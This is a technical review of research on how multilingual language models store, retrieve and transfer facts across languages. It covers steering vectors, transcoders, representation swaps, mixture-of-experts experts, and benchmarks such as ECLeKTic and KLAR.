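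The *recall vector* is an attempt to activate this mechanism. It is motivated by *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2025) had already reported, for three multilingual models, that the last token's state encodes both the language of the question and what to extract about its subject. Lu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 prompts with five worked examples before the question and averaged the last token's state over all relations and languages. They then added that average, without subtracting anything from it as they had for the translation vector, to the state in runs without examples. Adding twice the vector at layer 3 worked best on the validation data.

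The added vector is an average over hundreds of different facts, so it cannot supply a specific answer, such as the religion of Thailand. Yet adding it raised the share of non-English prompts with the right English answer at layer 21 from 29% to 52%, and accuracy from 20% to 39%. Many of the "failed recalls" therefore involved facts that Llama 3.2 already had and could retrieve with the vector's help. Switching off the five English heads after adding the vector sharply reduced accuracy, so the vector seems to work through them.

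*NaijaFacts* (2026) provides evidence from other models that converting the answer into words in the question's language is often not the problem. It tested eight models on questions about Nigeria in four Nigerian languages and asked for the answers in English. Compared with answering in the language of the question, average accuracy was 1.9 points higher for Yorùbá and 0.5 higher for Pidgin, but 0.9 lower for Hausa and 0.2 lower for Igbo. The paper concludes that the models lack these facts. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the answer was missing before the conversion into words, because Lu and colleagues' results show that a model can hold a fact but fail to retrieve it in one language.

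### Both vectors together

The table gives accuracy on the test half, in percent.

| | Unmodified | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.39 | 24.70 | 36.25 | 41.83 |
| Japanese | 6.45 | 19.49 | 31.45 | 33.87 |
| Korean | 10.48 | 24.19 | 29.03 | 29.03 |
| French | 46.40 | 47.20 | 46.00 | 48.40 |
| Spanish | 36.16 | 41.20 | 54.00 | 52.80 |
| All non-English prompts | 20.07 | 31.50 | 39.37 | 41.22 |
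| English | 61.29 | 58.87 | 72.18 | 63.71 |

Lu and colleagues report an average gain of 19.04 points with both vectors, and up to 37.6 points for the weakest language. Gains calculated from the table differ slightly, such as 39.4 points for Chinese, perhaps because the reported figures average several random splits of the data.

The recall vector alone adds 19 points, nearly all of the 21 that the two vectors add together, which fits the finding that most errors begin early. But the translation vector alone adds 11 points, so the table does not fit a clean separation into two kinds of failure. If one vector repaired translation and the other repaired recall, their combined gain should be roughly the sum of their separate gains, or more, since some questions need both repairs. The smaller combined gain suggests that the two vectors partly supply the same thing. The comparison is slightly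 inexact because the combined version adds the translation vector at layer 25 instead of 21 and doubles it.

What they share may be a signal that the model should give an answer at all. In Chinese, the unfinished sentence "Canada's official language is" is exactly how the question "What is Canada's official language?" begins, because the question word comes at the end. The Japanese and Korean prompts have the same ambiguity, while French and Spanish questions normally begin with the question word. Continuing with "what" would be normal Chinese but would count as an error. This would explain the "WHAT" in the middle layers, the 0% conversion rate in Chinese, and the much lower accuracy in the three Asian languages than in French and Spanish. This is a guess, and the amount of training text must matter too. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 1B* (2024), lists French and Spanish among the eight officially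 supported languages, but not Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

The recall vector also raised English accuracy by 11 points, so even in English, prompts without examples do not elicit everything the model has stored. The translation vector lowered English accuracy by 2 points. Using both vectors shrank the gap between English and the other languages from 41 points to 22, partly because English gained less from both than from the recall vector alone.

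The results hold beyond the original set-up, with exceptions. On KLAR, the dataset that Wang and colleagues built, the two vectors improved Llama 3.2 in 11 of 12 languages, by 36.5 points in Japanese and 29.5 in Chinese, but made it worse in Catalan. They improved Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B in most languages but made it worse in Dutch and Vietnamese. The vectors also helped on relations that Lu and colleagues had kept out of the data used to build them, which is evidence that they do more than favour common answers. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) applied the same difference-of-means method to three datasets, covering 19 languages and three models. It used one vector per language, added to the worked examples in the prompt, and improved on the unsteered baseline for every model and dataset.

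Having Llama 3.2 translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back did worse than the vectors, because errors accumulate across the steps. In one run, the model treated a question about the novel *Notre-Dame de Paris* as one about the cathedral and answered "Latin". Fine-tuning did better than the vectors overall, and so did putting five worked examples in the prompt. The examples concern other facts, so the accuracy they add must come from knowledge already in the model. Testing without examples will therefore overstate how much a model's knowledge differs between languages, particularly where an unfinished sentence can also be read as a question.

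## How much of the computation is shared between languages

Wang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both rely on a stretch of middle layers that works the same way in every language. Their evidence is that hidden states from different languages resemble each other there and that the logit lens often turns them into English words. A model that computes its answer separately in each language could produce the same evidence. To distinguish shared from separate computation, a researcher has to find the parts of the model that compute the answer, change them, and see what happens.

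### Features that respond to several languages

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained nine small language models to control how much English was in each one's training data. Four had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters and were trained on web text. Another four had 4 layers and were trained on short, simple stories. Within each group, English made up 20% to 90% of the training data, and the rest was split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The ninth model also had 12 layers but was trained without English. The team also examined Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

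An MLP is hard to interpret because each of its internal numbers tends to respond to many unrelated things. A *transcoder* is a second network that learns to imitate the MLP in a more readable way. It computes a long list of *features* from the MLP's input h:

z = ReLU(W·h + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a penalty during training keeps nearly all features at zero for any given token. The transcoder then rebuilds the MLP's output from the few active features. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature that reads its input at one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. A researcher can then trace which features activate which others, and which raise the probability of the predicted word.

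Harrasse and colleagues gave each feature a multilingual score based on the 100 text sequences that activated it most. They calculated the share *p* of those sequences in each of the five languages, then divided the entropy of the shares, −Σ *p* log *p*, by its maximum, log 5. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1. One that responds only to English and French, and equally to both, scores 0.43.

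In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output, whatever share of the training text was English. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. This is good evidence that the representations shared in the middle layers are not just English ones. English still has some influence when it dominates the training text, since the overlap between its features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84% as its share grew.

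Harrasse and colleagues call the sharing in the middle layers a property of the architecture. One model trained without English is not enough to establish that, and their 4-layer models had similar scores at every layer, so the pattern evidently depends on depth.

The score also doesn't measure what a feature does. A feature that responds to commas in all five languages scores 1 but plays no part in finding the capital of Canada. The traces help because they show clusters of multilingual features on the path to the predicted word in sentences such as one that lists the seasons. But these examples were selected and are very easy.

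### Features that set the language of the answer

Harrasse and colleagues found a small number of features in the last layers that are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. The tokens where they are inactive are mostly at the beginning of a text, where it may not yet be clear whether the language is French, English or German. These features draw directly on features in the early layers and on the tokens themselves, so information about the language may largely bypass the shared middle layers.

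To test these features, the team set one language's features to zero and added another's at the strengths they have when the prompt is translated into that language. The correct word in the new language then ranked much higher among the model's predictions. But the team usually had to change other features too or try a range of strengths to make it the top prediction. The late features therefore influence the output language but don't fully control it.

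Qian and Scherrer had less success with a similar intervention on Gemma 3 4B. They removed the features they had linked to one output language and added those linked to English, using three to seven features per layer. The output was in English in 0% to 5% of cases, no more than without the intervention. Copying the whole hidden state of the last token produced English in 76% to 97% of cases. Their test was harder because it counted finished outputs rather than a word's rank, and because they changed only one token at one layer.

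Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) give further evidence in *LinguaMap* that the last layers govern the output language. They distinguish a correct answer in the wrong language from a wrong answer in the right language. They fine-tuned only the final layers of Qwen-3-32B and Bloom-7.1B, which hold 3% to 5% of the parameters, and the models then replied in the intended language more than 98% of the time across six languages. Fine-tuning the whole model did about equally well. The 98% figure, which they call language consistency, doesn't measure whether the answers agree across languages. Their only claim about accuracy is that it did not suffer.

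### Three explanations for weak performance

If languages share the middle layers, it is unclear why models do worse in some languages. To investigate, Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on Arabic, Chinese or German, continued training the transcoder on the fine-tuned model, and compared each feature before and after. They reasoned that the features that changed a lot had been limiting the model's performance in that language.

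The largest changes were in the last layers, where the altered features raised the probability of words in the fine-tuned language and became stronger. The team offers three explanations for the weaker languages:

- The late features that produce the language's own words are too faint.
- The clusters of shared features in the middle layers respond too weakly to input in that language.
- The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, favours English, so the early layers are busy putting words back together.

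The tokenizer explanation has the clearest mechanism. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though it was trained on equal amounts of data from all five languages, and the model was still combining those fragments at layer 3 of 12. But the team used only one tokenizer, so they could not show that a better one would close the gap.

The fine-tuning argument is weaker, because the parts that change most in training aren't necessarily the ones that caused the problem. The last layers directly affect word probabilities, so they might change most whatever the language. Fine-tuning the same model further on English would have tested this, but the team reports results only for Arabic, Chinese and German.

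### Larger models and the words of the prompt's language

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that models answer inconsistently because they work in *subspaces* of individual languages (separate sets of directions in the space of hidden states), and that larger models do this more.

The models tested were Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion. The questions were multiple-choice and came from three benchmarks: Belebele (reading comprehension, 122 languages), mMMLU (general knowledge, 15 languages) and mHellaSwag (common sense, 10 languages). For each question, the answer options were ranked by the probability the model gave them. Cross-lingual consistency here is the Spearman rank correlation between two languages' rankings over all the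 questions. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

This measure compares how a model ranks all four options, so a model that always chose the same option in two languages but ordered the other three at random would score only 0.6. Qwen 2.5 3B could therefore be choosing the same option fairly often, even though it scored 0.28 on Belebele and 0.42 on each of the other two benchmarks. Lim and colleagues found that the larger models were more accurate but only slightly more consistent across languages.

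A logit lens analysis of every fourth layer compared the probability of the answer options in the prompt's language with that of the same options in English, using the logarithm of the ratio. In Gemma 2B, Gemma 9B and Qwen 3B, English had the higher probability in the middle layers. In Gemma 27B, the prompt's language overtook English at layer 22 and stayed ahead. The prompt's language also had the higher probability in intermediate layers of Qwen 7B and 32B.

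When a model favoured a language's native words, its answers in that language also tended to agree less with its answers in other languages. For the Qwen models, the correlation between the log ratio and consistency on mHellaSwag was −0.9 at all three sizes, though with only ten languages. On Belebele it was −0.4 for the 3B model, −0.2 for the 7B and 0.0 for the 32B. Lim and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language.

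Finally, they tried to push the models back towards English. For each language, they computed a difference vector from 50 questions and their English versions, similar to Lu and colleagues' translation vector. They then added a multiple of it while the model answered new questions. Gemma 2B became more accurate and its answers matched its English ones more often, with the best results at two to three times the vector's original length. Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy. The gains were smaller in the larger models, and Qwen 32B sometimes became more consistent but less accurate.

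### Whether the two findings conflict

The two studies measure different things. Take an answer that is a single token, and let *u*ₙ and *u*ₑ be the output vectors for the native word and the English word. At any layer, the logit lens gives

log (p(native) / p(English)) = *h* · (*u*ₙ − *u*ₑ).

The ratio therefore depends only on the hidden state's component along one direction. Suppose the hidden state *h* is the sum of *c*, which holds the content and is identical in every language, and *l*, which marks the language. Making *l* larger can shift the ratio from favoring English to favoring Chinese without changing *c*. So a model could share all the content between languages and still "work in Chinese" by this test.

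The plots that Lim and colleagues give as further evidence have the same problem. They show Gemma 27B's hidden states forming separate clusters by language after the middle layers, while Gemma 9B's stay mostly mixed until near the end. The plots use principal component analysis, which shows only the few directions in which the states vary most. If the language marker is large, these directions will mainly reflect the language, and any content common to all languages will be in directions that aren't plotted.

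The correlations with consistency are not conclusive either, because languages also differ in other ways, such as the amount of training text. Tokenization may also confound the correlations. Lim and colleagues normalize an answer's probability by its length, and the later pieces of a split word are often easy to predict, so languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces may look more "native". Models also tend to do badly in these languages.

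Steering is better evidence because it changes the model, not just the measurement. But the recall vector of Lu and colleagues, which doesn't encode any particular answer, also raised accuracy, even in English. The vector towards English may work the same way, by helping the model recognize the task. Higher accuracy alone would then bring the model's answers in other languages closer to its English ones.

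Still, Harrasse and colleagues don't refute the claim about size, because the largest model they examined has 1 billion parameters and the lean towards native words appeared in models with 7 billion or more. The two findings are compatible on present evidence. A large model may keep a shared core and add a stronger language-specific part, but nobody has yet measured how much of the answer depends on that part.

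### Similar representations and interchangeable ones

Two representations are similar if they have nearly the same geometry, and interchangeable if the model can use one in place of the other. Similarity is much easier to find than interchangeability.

*Centered Kernel Alignment* (CKA) is a common measure of whether questions that lie close together in a model's representations in one language also lie close together in another. It ignores rotation. For example, a model might represent answer A as a vector pointing east in English and north in Chinese, and answer B as one pointing north in English and west in Chinese. The two arrangements differ only by a quarter turn, so CKA gives a perfect score. But if a researcher copied the English state for B into the Chinese run, the later layers would treat it as A.

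Cosine similarity detects rotation, but it gives most weight to the largest components of the state. Two states can have a cosine of 0.95 and still differ in the small component that separates Ottawa from Toronto. Swapping one state for the other tests directly whether such a difference affects the output, because the later layers then compute from the swapped state.

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two kinds of evidence in five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They gave each model 250 school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept the 60 to 202 problems that the model got right in all six languages. They broke the hidden states into features with a *sparse autoencoder*, which resembles a transcoder but rebuilds the hidden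 state itself, using 128 active features per token. For pairs of languages, they then took the features active in both, replaced their values in one language's run with those from the other, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed.

They also trained a second autoencoder with an added incentive to give the same problem similar features in every language. It raised CKA at nearly every layer. If similar geometry meant interchangeability, swaps should have become less disruptive at nearly every layer too. After adjusting for the number of features swapped, they did so in only 39 of 78 combinations of model and layer:

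| Model | Features shared between languages, first autoencoder | Layers where the second autoencoder made swaps less disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

The second autoencoder easily raised the similarity score by describing the models' states differently, without changing the models, which is a reason to distrust the score.

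At layer 15 of Gemma, two languages shared 96.5% of their active features, but swapping the values of those features between the languages changed the model's most likely next token in 63% of cases. In a check at one layer, features from a different problem disturbed the model no more than features from the same problem in another language, probably because these features are active on almost any problem.

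The low figure for Llama also needs careful interpretation, because some of the missing overlap may be due to misaligned tokens. Bogdanov and Huang matched tokens by counting back from the end of the reasoning, up to 500 places, but the hundredth token from the end in Chinese may not belong to the same step as the hundredth in German. The features that the languages shared most consistently were also fairly superficial, such as markers for the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces the answer.

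A swap that leaves the output unchanged may mean that the two representations are interchangeable, or that later layers don't use them. As controls, Bogdanov and Huang therefore also swapped in features from other problems and shuffled values. These controls were more disruptive than the real swap in 25 of 28 comparisons, so the features usually carried information specific to the problem.

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) examines translation features in Gemma 2 and 3. In it, 22 features passed a strict test for recurring across languages, but only one had robust effects when the researchers intervened on it. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends checking whether intervening on a matched feature has the same effect in each language.

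### Copying an English state into a failing run

A swap that corrects a wrong answer is stronger evidence than one that just doesn't make answers worse. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for such corrections in Llama 3.1 8B.

One study measured the similarity of internal representations question by question. A story question counted as aligned if the story with its correct ending was closer to its own translation than to the translation of the same story with another ending. In 30 of 33 combinations of language, benchmark and measure, alignment with English was higher for questions the model answered correctly in both languages than for those it got right only in English, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. Measured alignment also depended heavily on the contrast used. At layer 14, 92.9% of Hindi story questions counted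 as aligned by the basic test, but only 64.9% did under a version that also compared the endings within each language.

The intervention copied the English hidden state into the Italian run for 148 Belebele questions that the model got right in English and wrong in Italian. At layer 14 and the second-to-last token, this corrected 68.9% of the answers. A control that copied the state from an unrelated English question whose correct option had the same letter corrected 41.2 percentage points fewer, or about 28%.

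This control removes the main doubt about Qian and Scherrer's reading test, where the model may have passed on only a letter. Here both donors had the same letter, so the extra corrections must come from something specific to the question. The later layers can evidently use content from an English run to answer in Italian, even though the Italian run failed to produce that content itself. So even when languages share a format, the model may not produce the content equally well in each of them.

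### Experts that several languages need

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) uses disagreement between languages to find where a model handles particular facts.

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces the MLP in most or all of its layers with many smaller ones, called experts, and a *router* picks a few of them for each token. The two models in the study, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, have 128 experts per layer and use eight per token. The router's choices show which experts the model used to produce an answer.

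The team asked each model hundreds of factual questions in 12, 31 or 42 languages, depending on the dataset. For questions that a model answered correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others, they looked for experts that the router weighted more heavily in the languages with correct answers. They ignored the first and last layers and any expert that was prominent in many questions, and subtracted each expert's average weight in each language. This left about 20 experts per question in GLM and 17 in Qwen, out of roughly 6,000. They then switched these experts off and asked the questions again in every language.

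| Right answers that became wrong | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts found for that question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Experts found for another question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random experts, same number | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The large gap between the first row and the others shows that these experts matter for particular facts. Because the team chose experts common to the languages in which the model succeeded, the result also suggests that these languages share some computation. The sharing is incomplete, however, because GLM lost the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions. For most questions, it could still answer in at least one language, perhaps through a different computation.

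Bandarkar and colleagues caution that the experts may help to retrieve a fact without storing it. Some of them may also only help to write the answer. The team averaged the router's weights over the whole text, including the model's reply, which contains the correct name in the languages where the model answered correctly.

They also repeated the procedure on 250 questions, using 11 English phrasings instead of 31 languages. Qwen was right on some phrasings and wrong on others for 125 questions, and it was inconsistent across languages on 139. For GLM, the figures were 76 and 158. At least in Qwen, rewording an English question can thus cause inconsistency on nearly as many questions as translating it, so some apparent differences between languages may be sensitivity to wording.

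Missing the right experts does not seem to be the only reason these languages fail. In a brief test, the team raised the router's scores for the identified experts in all languages, to send the failing languages' tokens to them, and saw no improvement. They suggest that the experts need input that earlier layers had not supplied.

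## Facts learned in one language and missing in another

Researchers studying a finished model usually can't tell which language it learned a fact in. If a model names Canada's capital correctly in English and in Chinese, it may have learned the fact in English and used it in Chinese, or learned it separately in both. To tell these cases apart, researchers need facts that the model saw in only one language, the *source language*, so they can ask about them in another, the *target language*. A model has a *knowledge barrier* if it can answer in the source language but not in the target language. The term comes from *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024).

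### Exam questions in several languages at once

Earlier evaluations compared a model's score on an English exam with its score on, for example, a French translation. Chua and colleagues objected that a good French score doesn't show transfer between languages, because the training text may have contained the same knowledge in French. They therefore mixed languages within each question of MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The question and each option appeared in a language chosen at random from English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. This format probably never appeared in a model's training text, so the model has to connect the languages to answer.

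All 15 models did worse on mixed-format questions than on English ones. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 68.6%, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 60.5% to 48.6%.

Some of the drop in accuracy is unrelated to factual knowledge, because the models evidently tend to avoid an option whose language differs from the rest, whether it is right or wrong. Translating only the correct option gave lower accuracy than any other format, while translating only one wrong option raised accuracy above the plain English score.

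Unfamiliarity with the format is a weaker explanation. Chua and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's gap between English and mixed questions was 11.9 points without worked examples and 13.4 points with them. Five examples in the same mixed format raised GPT-4's score to 77.7%, most of the way to its English score, but that English score was measured without examples.

### Teaching a model new facts in English

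The exam still doesn't show which language a model learned its facts in, so the team taught models facts by fine-tuning them on English documents about the Harry Potter books. They then asked the models 300 multiple-choice questions in five languages about characters and spells. The models scored best in English both before and after the training.

Harry Potter is a poor choice for this purpose, because the books exist in many languages and the models had already been trained on text about them. Nearly half the questions are also about what type of spell something is, and Google Translate may not keep "jinx", "hex" and "curse" distinct in every language.

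A second dataset, TOFU, avoids both problems. It consists of questions and answers about 200 authors whom GPT-4 invented, so a model can learn about them only from the fine-tuning. Models that had learned these facts in English again did best in English, but the scoring probably exaggerates the difference. Because the models tended to reply in English after English training, the scoring counted the words each answer shared with the English reference answer, even when the question was in French. A correct answer in French would therefore have scored badly.

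### Why translation ability doesn't remove the barrier

The same models translate well. Chua and colleagues scored translations with COMET, a program that predicts how people would rate them. Llama 2 7B scored 86.9 and GPT-4 scored 88.7 on translations into English from four European languages, compared with 89.0 for Google Translate.

When translating, a model has everything it needs in the prompt. To answer a factual question, it must retrieve the fact from its parameters, and its only cue is the wording of the question. Training doesn't force the model to turn a French question into English before the layers that retrieve facts. If the French wording doesn't retrieve the fact, the later layers have no answer to translate. Most of the errors Lu and colleagues counted in Llama 3.2 were retrieval failures of this kind.

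Mistral 7B scored 42.3% on the mixed exam when prompted with examples that translated the question first, compared with 49.5% when the examples were ordinary English questions. Translating first should help in principle, but sometimes a model translated the question and then kept writing without choosing an option.

Training on mixed-language text worked better. The team cut English Wikipedia text into documents, sentences or short runs of words, and translated each piece into one of the five languages at random. Each piece appeared in only one language, so the text contained no parallel translations. Fine-tuning on it raised scores on the Harry Potter quiz in all five languages, including English, although a keyword search had found no Harry Potter characters or spells in the text. The gain must have come from better use of facts the models already had, or from a better reading of the questions.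 Scores also rose in 11 languages that were not in the fine-tuning text.

Mixed-language training closed roughly a quarter of the gap between Llama 3 8B's scores on the English and mixed exams. With five examples in the prompt, its mixed-exam score rose from 51.7% to 54.6%, while its English score stayed at about 65%.

### Facts with a Wikipedia article in only one language

Chua and colleagues controlled the source language by adding facts to a model. In *ECLEKTIC*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) instead looked for facts that probably appear in only one language in a model's training data. They searched a July 2023 copy of Wikipedia in 12 languages for articles that existed in only one of them. For each language, they sampled 100 such articles with at least 100 views each that year, and had Google's Gemini write a question and answer from each article's opening sentences.

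Human annotators then discarded questions about general knowledge and added context that a foreign reader would need. A Hebrew question about the television series *Survivor*, for example, had to specify the Israeli version. The team translated the remaining 384 questions into the other 11 languages, for a total of 4,608. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The answer, Tobias Meister, has an article only in the German Wikipedia.

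The ECLeKTic dataset has two measures. *Overall success* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the source and the target language. The *transfer score* is the same share, counted only over questions that the model answers correctly in the source language. The first column of figures below is the share of facts that the model can recall in the source language, calculated by dividing overall success by the transfer score.

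The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores come from a blog post, Google Research's *ECLeKTic*.

| Model | Right in source language (calculated, %) | Overall success (%) | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 52.6 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64 | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 34.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 8.7 | 40.3 |
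| Mistral Nemo | 18 | 7.1 | 38.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9 | 1.6 | 17.2 |

The small open models mostly fail because they haven't learned the fact in any language. The barrier matters more for the large models, which recall over half of the facts in the source language but then fail to recall between a quarter and two-fifths of those facts in other languages.

Larger models are not necessarily better at transferring facts between languages. Goldman and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found that overall success kept rising with size, but the transfer score levelled off at about 14 billion parameters and gained only about 7 points from a further fivefold increase in size. The bigger models recalled more facts in the source language but transferred nearly the same proportion of them. Transfer can also improve without much growth in stored knowledge. From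 Gemini 2.0 Pro to 2.5 Pro, recall in the source language rose by about 4 points and the transfer score by 12.

Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and the best models of 2026 may well transfer more facts between languages. Researchers were still using the dataset in 2026. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) combines it with two reasoning benchmarks. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) pairs it with CLIKE, a benchmark of facts that do appear in the language of the question, to distinguish failures to transfer a fact from failures to recall it.

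The transfer scores may be too high. A fact with no French article may still appear on a French web page, and a model that read it there would appear to have transferred it. The total of 4,608 also includes each question in its own source language, where transfer is perfect by definition. If the averages include those cases, Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred about 62% of its facts to a different language, and OLMo 2 only about 10%. But a model may answer the same question differently on a second try even in the same language, which could make the scores too low.

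### Hints, and the passage itself

Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help. Telling it to use its knowledge from other languages raised overall success only slightly, from 34.5% to 35.3%. Naming the source language raised it to 41.4%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4%.

This suggests that the model had some of these facts and needed a better cue, but the effect on the barrier is smaller than it looks. Calculated as before, accuracy in the source language also rose with the hints, from about 55% to 59% with the language hint and 63% with the title hint. The loss between source and target language therefore shrank only from 21 points to 18 and 15, respectively. The title can also give away the answer, as in the Brad Pitt question, where the source article is the one about Tobias Meister.

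When the prompt included the relevant passage in the source language, overall success was 94.3%. Gemini could usually read a passage in one language and answer in another, which supports the explanation that translation ability is not enough because the difficulty is in retrieving the fact.

### How separate representations form during training

None of this explains why a model would store a fact so that it can be retrieved in only one language. To study that, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (*Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, 2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial data in which they controlled every fact. Most of the models had about 2 million parameters and six layers.

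The training data gave the city and year of birth and death for invented people. The team wrote these facts in two "languages", each with its own set of sentence templates made of random words. The languages shared no template words, but names, cities and years were spelled the same in both. Some facts were *parallel*, meaning they appeared in both languages in the training data, and the rest appeared in only one. The team varied the share of parallel facts from 0% to 30% and tested each model on the single-language facts, using templates from the other language.

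Every model learned to recall facts in the language of training with over 99% accuracy on templates it had not seen for that fact. Accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. One model transferred all the years but not all the cities, so transfer can differ between types of fact within the same model.

Translation errors can't explain these failures, because the answer was the same token in both languages. A model that correctly completed a sentence with "Bern" in one language failed to produce the same word in the other.

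The researchers compared the hidden states just before the answer at successive points in training. In models that later transferred badly, there was an early phase, around checkpoint 564, in which two sentences in the same language had similar states even if they stated different facts. In models that later transferred well, sentences stating the same fact had similar states in both languages. The *language unification score* measures this difference:

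U = average over facts of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

X is the set of hidden states for a fact in one language, Y is the set for the same fact in the other, and sim is the average cosine similarity. If two phrasings of a fact have a similarity of 0.8 within a language and 0.4 across languages, U is 0.5. A score of 1 means that changing the language alters the hidden states no more than changing the wording. An untrained model also scores about 1, because it doesn't distinguish anything. The team therefore multiplied U by accuracy in the training language to choose between checkpoints.

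Across training runs, U correlated with accuracy in the other language at 0.97. It was about as good as a small cross-language test at picking out the runs that transferred best. But a larger share of parallel facts raised both U and accuracy, which accounts for part of the correlation. Blum and colleagues did not swap hidden states between languages, so their result doesn't show that similar states are interchangeable.

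### Informative and extractable languages

Blum and colleagues propose that separation depends on how useful and how obvious the language of a text is to a model early in training. Before a model has learned any individual fact, it can reduce its errors by guessing common answers. If Madrid appears as a birthplace more often in one language's texts than in the other's, knowing the language improves the guess, so the language is *informative*. If the language is also *extractable*, meaning easy to recognize from the words, the model quickly builds a strong language signal into its hidden states. By the time it learns the facts, those states already differ by language.

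The team tested informativeness by adding new facts to the same starting data in two ways. The balanced version made every city and year equally common in both languages. The imbalanced version put the same additions in whichever language already had more of that city or year. Transfer was worst in the imbalanced version and better in the balanced one, even when no fact appeared in both languages. This is good evidence that parallel text is not the only way to encourage sharing. Parallel text may work partly by making the language less informative about the city or year.

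In an experiment on extractability, a tokenizer that treats each letter as a token replaced one that treats each word as a token. This makes two languages that use the same letters harder to tell apart. In one version all templates were in lowercase, and in another the second language was in capitals, which makes the language obvious again. Transfer was best in the lowercase version at every share of parallel facts. Because the two versions used the same tokenizer and sentences, the difference must come from how easily the model could identify the language.

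Neither ten times as many facts nor ten times as much training improved transfer. Models with a tenth of the parameters, or ten times as many, behaved much the same. More templates per language did improve transfer in a setting where no single word identified the language.

Extractability would also explain why a shared script predicts transfer so strongly in real models. However, generalizing from these experiments to real models is a large step, because the artificial languages have no grammar or related meanings, both of which a real model can use to connect languages. The names of real people and places also often change spelling between languages, a difficulty the experiment left out.

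### Removing Persian mentions from the training text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on real text in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained only on English text and code, and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They then repeated the Persian training with certain facts removed from the text and tested whether the model could still answer questions about those facts in Persian.

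The test used 500 facts of 20 types, such as where a person was born or what a country's capital is. A native speaker wrote the Persian sentences, which avoids the machine-translation faults in datasets such as KLAR. The model chose among five candidate answers by giving each completed sentence a probability. The wrong answers were similar to the right one, such as other large cities in the same country, so that guessing from a person's name would not help much.

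The team compared several versions of the Persian training text. The table gives the model's accuracy in Persian, in percent, for all facts, for facts it got right in English, and for facts it got wrong in English.

| Persian training text | All facts | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |
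| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |

Removing every sentence that names the subject deleted 8.5% of the text. Randomly removing 7.8% of the text, while keeping every sentence that named a subject or an answer, did not lower accuracy. The accuracy loss from the first removal therefore comes from the missing facts, not from having less Persian text.

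Removing only the sentences that name a subject and its answer together wasn't enough. Among the facts the model got wrong in English, it still got 30.1% right in Persian, and it could hardly have transferred those from English. Oji and colleagues suggest that it pieced them together from neighbouring sentences. Studies that filter training text this way will overstate transfer.

The main result is that, after the strictest removal, the model got 258 of the 500 facts right in English and 103 of those (39.9%) right in Persian as well. These might simply be easy facts, but the model with no Persian training did only 3 points better in Persian on facts it got right in English than on the rest, compared with 15.5 points for the model after removal. Most of that larger difference is therefore transfer.

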